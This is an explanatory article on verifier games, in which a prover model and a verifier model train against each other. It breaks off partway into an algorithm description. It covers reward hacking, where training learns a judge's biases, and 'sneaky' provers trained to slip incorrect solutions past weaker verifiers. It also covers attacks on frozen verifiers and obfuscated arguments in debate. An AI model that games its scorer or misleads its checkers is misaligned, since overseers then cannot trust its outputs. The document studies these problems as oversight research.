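# The verifier game: training a prover and a verifier against each other when answers are hard to check

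## Why some outputs are hard to reward, and what the verifier game proposes

A verifier game trains two AI models together. One model, the prover, produces answers and earns reward when the other, the verifier, accepts them. The verifier earns reward for telling good answers apart from bad answers that look good. Researchers have proposed the game for work that no simple program can mark, such as written proofs, factual prose and fiction. It is a form of reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train language models to solve mathematical problems and write code. Reinforcement learning needs someone or something to supply the scores, and the case for the verifier game starts from that weakness.

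### From scores to training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning shifts these probabilities. The model samples several answers to the same prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a numerical reward. An update then makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

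"High" here means high for the group. In the version that Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, apply to short fiction, the push that each answer receives is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model's four answers are 408, 398, 418 and 428. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The right answer gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. If all four had been right, every push would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

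The scorer in this example can be a few lines of code that compare the answer with an answer key. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, meaning one that a fixed program computes, either by matching a key or by running tests on a piece of software. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) attributes the success of such rewards in mathematics and coding to their reliability and to the model's inability to directly manipulate them during training. However, the program checks only the end of the answer. As *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, the update reinforces any chain of reasoning that arrives at the correct result, including one with a mistake in it. This may not matter much for arithmetic, but it matters for a proof, where the reasoning is what the model is asked to produce.

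Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, also found fixed rules surprisingly narrow, even in subjects with structured answers. They replaced the rules with a language model that compares each answer with a reference answer. Using a scorer with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), they trained a model of the same size to outperform one with 72 billion. But the scorer's task is fairly easy, because it only has to judge whether an answer agrees with the reference.

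When there is no reference answer, developers commonly use one of two substitutes. One is a reward model, which learns to score answers from past judgements, typically people's choices between pairs of answers. It usually stays frozen while the other model trains against it. The other substitute is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the answer and instructions, often a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a score. Many tasks need such a substitute. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended work such as advice, explanation and creative writing.

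### Over-optimisation

Both substitutes make mistakes, and training reinforces outputs that exploit them. For example, a judge that marks stories from 0 to 1 might add 0.05 to any story that ends with a sunset. If the model samples four equally good stories and one ends with a sunset, the scores might be 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65. Relative to the average, the sunset story gets +0.0375 and the others get −0.0125. The sunset is the only reason the scores differ, so the model learns from this prompt only to end with a sunset. After some hundreds of updates, every story ends that way, and the average score has risen without the stories getting any better.

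This is over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking or Goodharting, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. A small but consistent bias is enough to start it, because the update responds to even slight differences within the group.

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write fiction for a judge with a fixed rubric. The rubric score climbed steadily until it was close to its maximum. Meanwhile, they had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, compare the trained model's stories with those of the untrained original and pick the better of each pair. Averaged over five runs, the trained model's win rate rose early to between 55% and 65% and then stayed there. So the training helped at first, but after that the model was mostly learning what the judge rewarded. GPT-5.2 is also a model judge, however, so the experiment directly shows only that the two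 judges' assessments diverged, with the judge not used in training standing in for quality.

A frozen scorer cannot adapt to this. Its owners can collect human judgements of the model's new behaviour and train a replacement, but these judgements are expensive, and the new scorer will have its own flaws.

### Costly truth and missing truth

"Hard to check" describes two situations that call for different remedies. In one, the answer is either right or wrong, as with a written proof, but finding out which takes a lot of work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written solutions, some of them partial, to 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. That leaves more than 200 results for people to read. Within four days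 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs, a rate that Leech and colleagues regard as normal for frontier mathematics. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, but reading a result takes longer than producing it. Later that month OpenAI announced three more discoveries in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

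Still, competent readers with enough time should eventually agree on whether a proof is correct. If a verifier accepts a false one, somebody can in principle demonstrate the error. Most factual prose is similar in that each claim is true or false, but looking it up takes work.

No amount of money can buy an answer key for a story. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, mentions a *New York Times* quiz in which readers preferred AI-written text to passages by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. Further study would not show that the readers who chose McCarthy were wrong. Even after paying for more opinions, the designer of a training scheme still has to decide whose opinions count, or replace them with something else, such as a rubric or a body of admired human writing.

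A modest number of resource-intensive checks can calibrate a lightweight scorer for proofs, because whether a proof is correct is a matter of fact. For fiction, someone has to choose the standard, and a verifier can match it perfectly and still reward stories that many people dislike.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Any use of a learned scorer relies on the assumption that a model can recognise good answers that the model being trained cannot yet reliably produce. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the working premise of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and of the simpler method of sampling many answers and keeping the best.

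The best-known statement of the idea comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. The asymmetry is that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. His "verifier's law" builds on it: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By verifiable he means that

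- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check tracks quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked, beyond a bare pass or fail.

Sudoku fits well because solving a puzzle takes a lot of trial and error, while checking a finished grid is trivial. Wei adds that preparation can create an asymmetry. Reading someone's code for errors is tedious, but checking it takes moments once a good set of tests exists. He also notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it does people good would take years. On his list, an informal proof fails mainly on speed, and a story fails on the first item.

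Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He notes that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the sample was bound to favor easily verified tasks. Todd disputes the pessimistic reading of such ideas, that AI will stay weak wherever checking is hard. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree and that skill carries over from more checkable tasks to less checkable ones. On one set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. He allows that creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. These trends are good evidence that AI can still improve at tasks that are hard to check. They don't show which scorers the developers used, and learned verifiers may be part of the explanation.

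Direct measurements of the asymmetry between checking and producing answers are hard to interpret, partly because the term covers several things. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes two of them. One is the difference between recognising a fact, which resembles picking a name from a list, and recalling it. The other is the difference between checking a solution to a problem and searching for one. A model need not have the same advantage in both.

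For fiction, Motwani and colleagues define the gap as the expected quality of the answer a model picks from several of its own, minus the expected quality of a single answer. They had a model write several stories, compare every pair, and keep the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 then judged the kept story against other stories for the same prompt. Choosing between two stories beat taking the first one, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. It was also larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. So small models can pick stories that are better than their average one, at least in GPT-5.2's judgment.

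For mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to open-ended problems, and compared their judgments with those of human annotators. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a checker that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, and so would match the writer's score.

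Other results point the opposite way. In an experiment reported in Hazy Research's *Weaver* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, answered each of a set of PhD-level science questions 100 times. At least one answer was right for 82.8% of the questions, but the most frequent answer was right for only 45.5%, barely better than the 42.9% for the first answer. The questions are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses inflate the 82.8% figure, and counting votes is a crude way of choosing. Still, a model can have the right answer among its samples and lack a good way to pick it out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* also cites a study of software testing in which language models were better at writing checks for whether a program behaves correctly than at telling which of those checks were correct.

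Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) observes that when a question has a single right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. When many answers are acceptable, the producer needs to find only one and may pick an easy one, while the checker must be able to judge any answer it is given. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that differ in structure by giving one an extra link, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks differ can take far more work.

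This last point may matter most for training. A verifier that does well on the average answer can still fail in use, because the prover generates the answers it checks, and the reward steers the prover towards those the verifier gets wrong.

### What the game changes

In a verifier game the scorer keeps learning too. After the prover has trained for a while, its newest answers are added to the verifier's training data, including bad ones that the verifier had accepted. In the sunset example, the verifier would train on hundreds of mediocre stories with sunsets, learn that a sunset is no sign of quality, and stop rewarding it. The prover must then find another weakness or write better stories, and the designers hope that weaknesses become harder to find than improvements. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) presents an early experiment of this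 sort with language models, in which the prover played both a helpful and a sneaky role. The verifier can learn from having accepted a bad answer only if something marks that answer as bad. This can be an answer key, an external checking tool, human grades or a stock of human-written examples, though some schemes rely on nothing outside the game.

### The "universal verifier" reports

In August 2025, press accounts suggested that OpenAI already had a scorer for work of every kind. They trace back to "Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon", which Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew published in The Information, a technology news site, on 4 August. The article starts from the premise that reinforcement learning works best when researchers can verify answers quickly. The story spread in large part through summaries. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps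 are unlikely*, which draws on The Information's reporting about GPT-5, contains the two most repeated claims: that the verifier automatically rates the quality of answers even in subjective tasks like creative writing, and that OpenAI used it for the model that had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other summaries described a language model that grades another model's answers and consults various sources to do so.

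Readers guessed at the missing details. A LessWrong commenter, proverestimator, asked whether the method might resemble OpenAI's 2024 game or a related scheme in which two models debate a proof. The commenter also noted that the debate scheme examines only doubtful steps, whereas the reported verifier seemed to check all of them. Others guessed that the method used an ordinary model judge with more computing time and better tools. The summaries are consistent with either guess. It is unclear from them whether the verifier kept learning while the prover trained against it, which the game requires.

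OpenAI's public statements about the olympiad model were more general. According to The Decoder, the company attributed the result to broad advances in reinforcement learning and computing power, and said the model had "very little" tuning for the olympiad and used no external tools.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the method since. Its system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model, describes reinforcement learning in general terms, and the 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking uses much the same wording. The 2024 paper seems to be the only OpenAI publication that shows a prover and a verifier being trained against each other, and it came out a year before the reports. The reports are therefore reasonable evidence that a leading laboratory uses a learned scorer on hard-to-check work, but they provide very little evidence about whether the verifier game works.

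## The theory: when does playing the game produce a trustworthy verifier?

In a verifier game, the verifier learns from a prover that is rewarded when the verifier makes mistakes. The verifier might come to make few mistakes that the prover can exploit, or it might learn to ignore the prover. The outcome depends on each player's rewards, who moves first and how many messages they exchange. Researchers have worked out the outcomes for several versions of the game, using ideas from interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s.

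### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier that a statement is true. The two exchange messages, and the verifier then accepts or rejects.

Suppose the prover claims that two networks differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier cannot check this alone, so it secretly flips a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles the labels, and asks the prover which network the shuffled copy came from. If the networks really differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they have the same structure, the copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. Over 20 rounds, a prover making a false claim has about a one in a million chance of guessing right every time.

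Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition. Let $X$ be the set of possible problems and $S$ the set of those whose correct answer is yes. A prover $p$ and a verifier $v$ form a valid proof system if, for some error rates with $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$, they satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: if $x$ is in $S$, then $v$ accepts with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$ after talking to $p$.
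- Soundness: if $x$ is not in $S$, then $v$ rejects with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$ after talking to any prover whatsoever.

In the network example, $\epsilon_c$ is 0, and $\epsilon_s$ is 1/2 after one round and about one in a million after 20. The condition on the sum means the verifier accepts every true claim more often than any false one. Repeating the protocol can then make both errors as small as desired.

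Completeness needs only one good prover, but soundness must hold against every prover, including ones that nobody has built yet. Soundness is therefore a much stronger requirement than a high score on a test set. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise distinguishes a limit on false acceptance for every prover strategy from an average error over some distribution of tasks. It also notes that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly, which is a demanding assumption for a neural network.

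### A verifier that learns what to check

In a classical interactive proof, a mathematician designs the verifier's procedure. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, wanted a neural network to discover such a procedure by playing against a prover. Their game is about yes/no problems. The prover reads the problem $x$ and sends a single message $z$. The verifier reads both and states a probability $p_v$ for each answer. Each player tries to minimise a loss:

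$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(\text{yes} \mid x, z)\right]$$

where $y$ is the true answer and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems. The quantity $-\log p$ is 0 when the probability is 100%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. So the verifier's loss is low when it gives the true answer, and the prover's loss is low when the verifier says yes, whatever the truth.

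The players' interests coincide when the true answer is yes, so the prover gains by sending evidence that the verifier can check, but they conflict when the true answer is no, and the prover then gains by misleading the verifier. A single prover therefore plays both the helpful and the sneaky role. Training requires problems with known answers because the verifier's loss is computed from the true answer.

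### Who moves first

A player's strategy is its full set of network weights, which fixes how it would respond to any problem. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its own loss by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the follower) then picks its best reply. The leader takes this reply into account when choosing. If the verifier leads, its weights satisfy

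$$w_v^* = \arg\min_{w_v} \mathcal{L}_v\left(w_v,\, w_p^*(w_v)\right)$$

where $w_p^*(w_v)$ is the prover's best reply to $w_v$. In a Nash equilibrium, the verifier would instead treat the prover's weights as fixed.

The problem can appear before, between or after the players' choices, which makes eight possible orderings. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight, assuming the verifier has at least one complete and sound strategy available.

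| Order of events | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, problem | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
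| Problem, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, both players at once | No | Trivial verifier |

A version of the example in their proofs makes the failures easier to see. Half of all problems have the answer yes. The prover can send a certificate, which exists only if the answer is yes, an admission, which it can send only if the answer is no, or a blank page, which it can always send. The verifier receives only the message. In the desirable outcome, the prover sends a certificate whenever one exists, and the verifier answers yes to certificates and no to everything else.

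The trivial verifier can appear whenever the verifier is given the problem before it chooses its strategy. Every verifier reads a problem before judging it, but here it can also tailor its weights to that problem. If the answer is yes, the strategy "always say yes" has zero loss without any help from the prover, but it is useless for the next problem. A network that memorises the answers to its training problems is in much the same position.

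Flood-the-zone happens when the prover leads. If the prover commits to sending certificates for yes-problems and admissions for no-problems, the verifier's best reply is to accept both as true, which makes the prover's loss on the no-problems infinite. If the prover commits to sending only blank pages, the verifier's best reply is to output 50% every time, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover is therefore better off giving the verifier no information. Whatever strategy the prover commits to, the verifier's best reply gives yes an average probability of 50%, since half the answers are yes. The prover's loss rises more when the probability on a problem is below 50% than it falls when the probability is equally far above, so the prover does best when it is 50% on every problem. Anil and colleagues took the name from the media tactic of spreading so much rubbish that people can no longer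 tell what is true.

The coordination problem can arise when both players choose at the same time. Suppose the prover sends only blank pages and the verifier outputs 50% for every message. The prover gains nothing by sending certificates that the verifier would ignore, and the verifier gains nothing by reading pages that contain no information. Since neither can improve alone, this is a Nash equilibrium. The desirable outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, and the definition does not favour it over this one.

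If the verifier leads, both bad outcomes disappear. A verifier that commits to saying 50% has a loss of 0.69. A verifier that commits to accepting blank pages will get blank pages for every no-problem, and its loss will be infinite. But if it commits to accepting only certificates, the prover's best reply is to send one whenever it can, and the verifier's loss is zero. Any weakness in the verifier's strategy raises its loss, because the prover exploits it. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits before seeing the problem, an outcome is an equilibrium if and only if it is complete and sound. This holds whether the prover sees the problem before or after choosing its own strategy.

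### Finding the equilibrium by training

In practice, training only approximates this. Training the verifier as a true leader would require calculating how the prover's best reply shifts with every change in the verifier's weights, which takes a lot of computing. Instead, Anil and colleagues update the two networks in turn and look for a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium with the verifier as leader is also a Nash equilibrium, so this method can find the desirable outcome, but they have to test afterwards whether it did.

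For the certificate example, they prove that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, reaches it. Suppose the prover starts by sending a certificate for half of the yes-problems, an admission for half of the no-problems, and a blank page for the rest. A blank page is then equally likely to come from either kind of problem, so the verifier estimates a 50% chance that the answer is yes. Its estimate is nearly 100% for a certificate and nearly 0% for an admission, so the prover learns to send more certificates for yes-problems and more blank pages for no-problems. Once it sends certificates for 80% of yes-problems and admissions for only 20% of no-problems, one blank page in five comes from a yes-problem, and the verifier lowers its estimate for blank pages to 20%. The prover now gains even more by replacing a blank page with a certificate, and the process continues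 until every yes-problem gets one.

The proof assumes that the prover initially sends every available message at least occasionally and that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. When the prover is the leader, the same method converges to the prover sending blank pages.

### Two toy experiments

Anil and colleagues then trained small networks on two tasks. One was the certificate example, known as a binary erasure channel, with 16 possible tokens. One token stood for the certificate, one stood for the admission, and the other 14 each served as a blank page.

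The other task, FindThePlus, used images of 10×10 red and blue pixels, each containing a single 3×3 plus sign. The prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, could tell it where to look. The networks learned a sensible procedure on their own. The prover pointed to the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it pointed to the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

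High accuracy during training would be weak evidence that the verifier was trustworthy, because it might have learned to rely on a quirk in the prover's messages that gave away the answer. So the researchers froze the verifier and attacked it, both by continuing to train the prover against it and by using an optimiser to search directly for messages it would accept. They ran the same attacks on verifiers trained with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the true answer.

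All the verifiers had a recall of 1.0, meaning that they accepted every yes-problem. Those from the game also had a precision of 1.0 (every problem they accepted was a yes-problem), except for 0.99 on FindThePlus under the direct search. The paper reports a precision of 0 throughout for the cooperatively trained verifiers. This can't be right, because a verifier that accepts every yes-problem must have a precision above zero. Elsewhere the paper calls the same measure specificity, the share of no-problems that the verifier rejects, which fits much better. On that reading, the attackers could get these verifiers to accept every no-problem. Their prover had never misled them in training, so nothing in training taught them to check.

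The near-perfect scores come from favourable selection. On the erasure channel, the researchers kept training until the scores against the attacks reached 1.0. For FindThePlus, they reported the best of four runs, at its best point in training, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout. The experiments are good evidence that the game can produce a robust verifier when a simple checking procedure exists, but much weaker evidence that it does so reliably.

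### From yes or no to full solutions

A language model writes out a whole solution to a problem, and there may be countless possible answers. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) adapts the game to this case. The prover receives the problem and one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. The verifier gives the solution a score $v$ between 0 and 1, and its loss is lowest when it scores every correct solution 1 and every incorrect one 0. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches an answer key.

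Their definitions of completeness and soundness change accordingly. Completeness means that for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier scores it 1. Soundness means that the verifier scores 0 on every incorrect solution that any prover of the same class could write.

The prover's reward $r(v, q)$ depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits the role. If it does, $q = 1$: the solution is correct and the prover is helpful, or it is incorrect and the prover is sneaky. Otherwise $q = 0$. The theorem puts two conditions on the reward:

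$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \quad \text{for all } v_1, v_2$$

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \quad \text{whenever } v_1 > v_2$$

In words, a solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards. For example, the reward could be $1 + v$ for solutions that fit the role and 0 for all others. Provers are usually rewarded with the verifier's score alone, which breaks the first condition because an incorrect solution then gets the same reward as an equally convincing correct one.

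Under these conditions, Kirchner and colleagues prove that the players are at an equilibrium with the verifier as leader exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Suppose first that both properties hold. The helpful prover already earns the maximum, $r(1,1)$. The sneaky prover earns $r(0,1)$ because the verifier recognizes every incorrect solution, and switching to a correct one would earn it less. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it cannot improve either, and the players are at an equilibrium.

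Now suppose the prover and verifier are at an equilibrium. The verifier's loss must be zero, because otherwise the verifier, as leader, could choose a better strategy. If the helpful prover wrote an incorrect solution to some problem, it could get a higher reward by writing a correct one. If it wrote a correct solution that scored less than 1, the verifier's loss would be above zero. Neither is possible at an equilibrium, so completeness holds.

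Soundness requires that no incorrect solution scores above 0 at an equilibrium where the verifier's loss is zero. Suppose one did. The sneaky prover's current solution is either incorrect, in which case the zero loss means the verifier scores it 0, or correct, in which case it doesn't fit the sneaky role. In both cases the prover could increase its reward by switching to the higher-scoring incorrect solution, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

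The verifier doesn't have to accept every correct solution, as long as the helpful prover avoids writing the ones it rejects. The game might therefore make solutions easier to check, because the helpful prover has to find correct solutions that the verifier can recognise. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends the theorem to a game in which a separate model rewrites the solutions.

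Real language models do not satisfy several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem lets the prover be any fixed function from problems to solutions, so it can always find a correct solution, and a convincing mistake if there is one. A real prover's answers are partly random, and it misses many correct solutions and many convincing mistakes. A verifier could therefore appear sound only because the sneaky prover was not good enough to find its weaknesses, and a stronger prover might find them later.

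The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. So the theorem shows that the incentives are right, but not whether a weak verifier can follow them.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that training neural networks is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently. They train the verifier and the prover in turn, hoping to get close to it. Their verifier learns from earlier provers' solutions instead of anticipating the next prover's reply, as a true leader would. They therefore test for a weaker property than the theorem guarantees, namely that the verifier accepts most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and resists attacks of limited strength.

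Another limitation is that the answer key covers only final answers, so even perfect soundness in this sense would not make the verifier a reliable judge of written proofs.

### What more messages add

In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day object that this loses most of the power of interactive proofs. The equilibrium result requires zero soundness error, and proof systems with zero soundness error can handle only problems in the class NP, where every yes-answer has a certificate that a fast, deterministic algorithm can check. In the network example, the verifier succeeded because it could ask questions, keep its coin flips secret and tolerate a small risk of error.

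Allowing some error in the one-message game does not solve this. Hammond and Adam-Day give a counterexample in which being at an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. The problem is that the verifier's loss is an average. Suppose half of all problems have the answer yes, and the verifier can use one of two rules. The first accepts every true claim and rejects each false one 60% of the time. The second decides correctly 98% of the time on most problems, but 99% of the time it accepts a rare kind of false claim that makes up 1% of all problems. The average loss is about 0.26 for the first rule and 0.07 for the second, so training favours the second. But only the first is valid. Repeating it with fresh coin flips would catch nearly every false claim, while a prover could repeatedly get the rare false claims past the second rule.

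Their alternative, which they call a neural interactive proof, lets the verifier question the prover over several rounds and replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\mathcal{L}^v = \mathcal{L}^{WC}_{yes} + \mathcal{L}^{WC}_{no}, \qquad \mathcal{L}^p = \mathcal{L}^{WC}_{yes} - \mathcal{L}^{WC}_{no}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{WC}_{yes}$ is the verifier's error rate on the yes-problem that it handles worst, and $\mathcal{L}^{WC}_{no}$ is the same for no-problems. These are the completeness and soundness errors. The verifier tries to minimise both, while the prover tries to get true and false claims alike accepted. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier as leader.

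However, nobody can measure the worst case over all possible problems. Training on the average case instead can be enough if the verifier's error changes little between similar problems and the training data covers the range of problems well. Another option is to add an adversary that searches for the problems on which the verifier does worst.

### A second prover, and debate

Another option is to add a second prover. Hammond and Adam-Day compare what a verifier can check in theory under each of these designs, assuming that the verifier is a fast algorithm that can make random choices and that the provers have unlimited computing power.

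| Design | Provers | Messages | Problems the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | 1 | One | NP: a short certificate exists |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | Many | PSPACE: solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes |
| Debate | 2, opposed | Many | PSPACE |
| Two-prover version | 2, same goal | Many | NEXP: a certificate exists but may be astronomically long |

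In the two-prover version, the provers may agree on a story beforehand but can't talk to each other once the questions start, so the verifier can check their answers against each other. Another design, the Merlin–Arthur classifier, has a helpful prover and a hostile prover that each choose evidence to show the verifier, which may answer "not sure". *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies this design to images and measures completeness and soundness separately for each class of image, but it treats the theory as motivation and does not measure the guarantee directly.

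Debate is the best known of these designs in AI safety. Two provers defend opposing claims, and the verifier decides who is right. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why safety researchers turned to it even though a single prover can in theory cover the same class of problems. The single-prover result assumes that the task has a precise mathematical description. It fails if the task involves consulting an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect, such as human judgement or a large database. The result for debate still holds with an oracle, roughly because the honest debater can point to the step where the opponent went wrong, and the verifier needs to consult the oracle only about that step.

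Debate assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them has an incentive to tell the truth. The second assumption is likely to hold only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true. A dishonest debater might also make a long argument whose flaw is very hard to find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Chen and colleagues therefore look for single-prover proofs that still work with an oracle. Earlier work showed that this is impossible in general, because a result may depend on every oracle answer, and the verifier would have to check them all. But it is possible if the result is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small share of the answers changes. Suppose a verdict rests on 10,000 human judgements and would survive errors in any 1% of them. To change the verdict, a cheating prover must falsify more than 100 judgements, and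 500 random checks would expose at least one more than 99% of the time. The full protocol also has to establish that the prover asked the oracle the right questions.

Many hard-to-check tasks don't have this property. Chen and colleagues' opening example is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, so one bad passage among thousands would change the verdict. One false step in a mathematical proof would do the same. Even if several people answer each question and the majority answer is used, as Chen and colleagues suggest, the outcome still depends on the few answers about the bad passage, which random checks would probably miss.

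### Tests on graphs and code

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several designs. In a warm-up task, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes had the same structure. They made the verifier too weak to do this alone. The verifier learned to classify the valid cases almost perfectly when it had several rounds with one prover, while the one-message game, debate and the two-prover version brought no improvement. But the task strongly favours the multi-round, one-prover design, because the verifier can pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. This strategy is impossible if the verifier cannot ask questions, and harder to learn with two provers.

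In the second, more realistic task, a verifier judged whether a Python program met a written specification. The data came from 4,877 programming problems, each with one working human-written solution and one into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the conversations in which it had earned a reward.

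Every design modestly outperformed a verifier trained alone. The multi-round game with one prover and the two-prover version did best, improving accuracy by around 11%. To approximate the worst case, the researchers ran the verifier ten times on each program and counted the programs it misjudged every time. Most designs did considerably better than the lone verifier on this measure, and the two-prover version did best.

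Debate lagged behind because its verifier rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day think the most likely reason is that a debater arguing for rejection only has to claim that one line has a bug, while its opponent must defend every line. The training method made the problem worse by keeping only conversations that ended in the right verdict, so a verifier that already tended to reject was trained mostly on correct rejections.

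To correct for this, the researchers replaced the verifier's verdict with the true answer in some of the training conversations. In every design, especially debate, this reduced the number of programs that the verifier always misjudged. But it also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate, so part of the original 11% gain probably reflects a poorly trained baseline. Neither experiment used the worst-case or leader-follower training methods that the theory recommends, so the experiments test the form of the conversation more than the theorems.

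### How capable must the verifier be?

The theorems require that the verifier be able to carry out a sound and complete strategy, and several experiments suggest that this requirement matters in practice. When Hammond and Adam-Day varied the size of the verifier in the graph task, talking to the prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to solve it with help. Kirchner and colleagues found that training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, although they could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

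More recent models show a similar pattern. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debates about code and logic and found that debate beat their baselines only if the judge was above a certain level of capability. Pairings above that level included Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers, because a single prover arguing for its own answer can make the judge more inclined to agree, which raw accuracy could hide.

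*Trust but Verify* (2026) shows what can happen below the threshold. It used frozen language models as prover and verifier, and compared the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepted with that of the answers it rejected. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the two accuracies were nearly equal, so the verdicts were close to chance. The paper attributes this to the verifier not knowing enough about the subjects to recognise a sound argument or spot a flawed one. These models had not trained against each other, so the result does not show how far playing the game could lower the threshold.

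## Training a helpful and a sneaky prover against a smaller verifier

Kirchner and colleagues designed an algorithm, which they call checkability training, that approximates the game they had analysed, and tested it on models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiments, the verifier's pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The small verifier stood in for a human reader. People are too slow and expensive to judge every solution during training, but if a solution is clear enough for a weak model to check, a person may be able to check it too. Using models also let the researchers vary the gap in ability between prover and verifier.

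The tasks were grade-school word problems with numerical answers. In one, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. The answer key gives the father's age as 45.

### One round of the algorithm

The researchers started from a public set of such problems and added 100,000 generated by ChatGPT, so that a shortage of data would not limit training. They gave half the problems to the verifier and the other half to the prover, so a verifier that only memorised the answers to its own half would be no use for scoring the prover's solutions.

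Each round then goes as follows:

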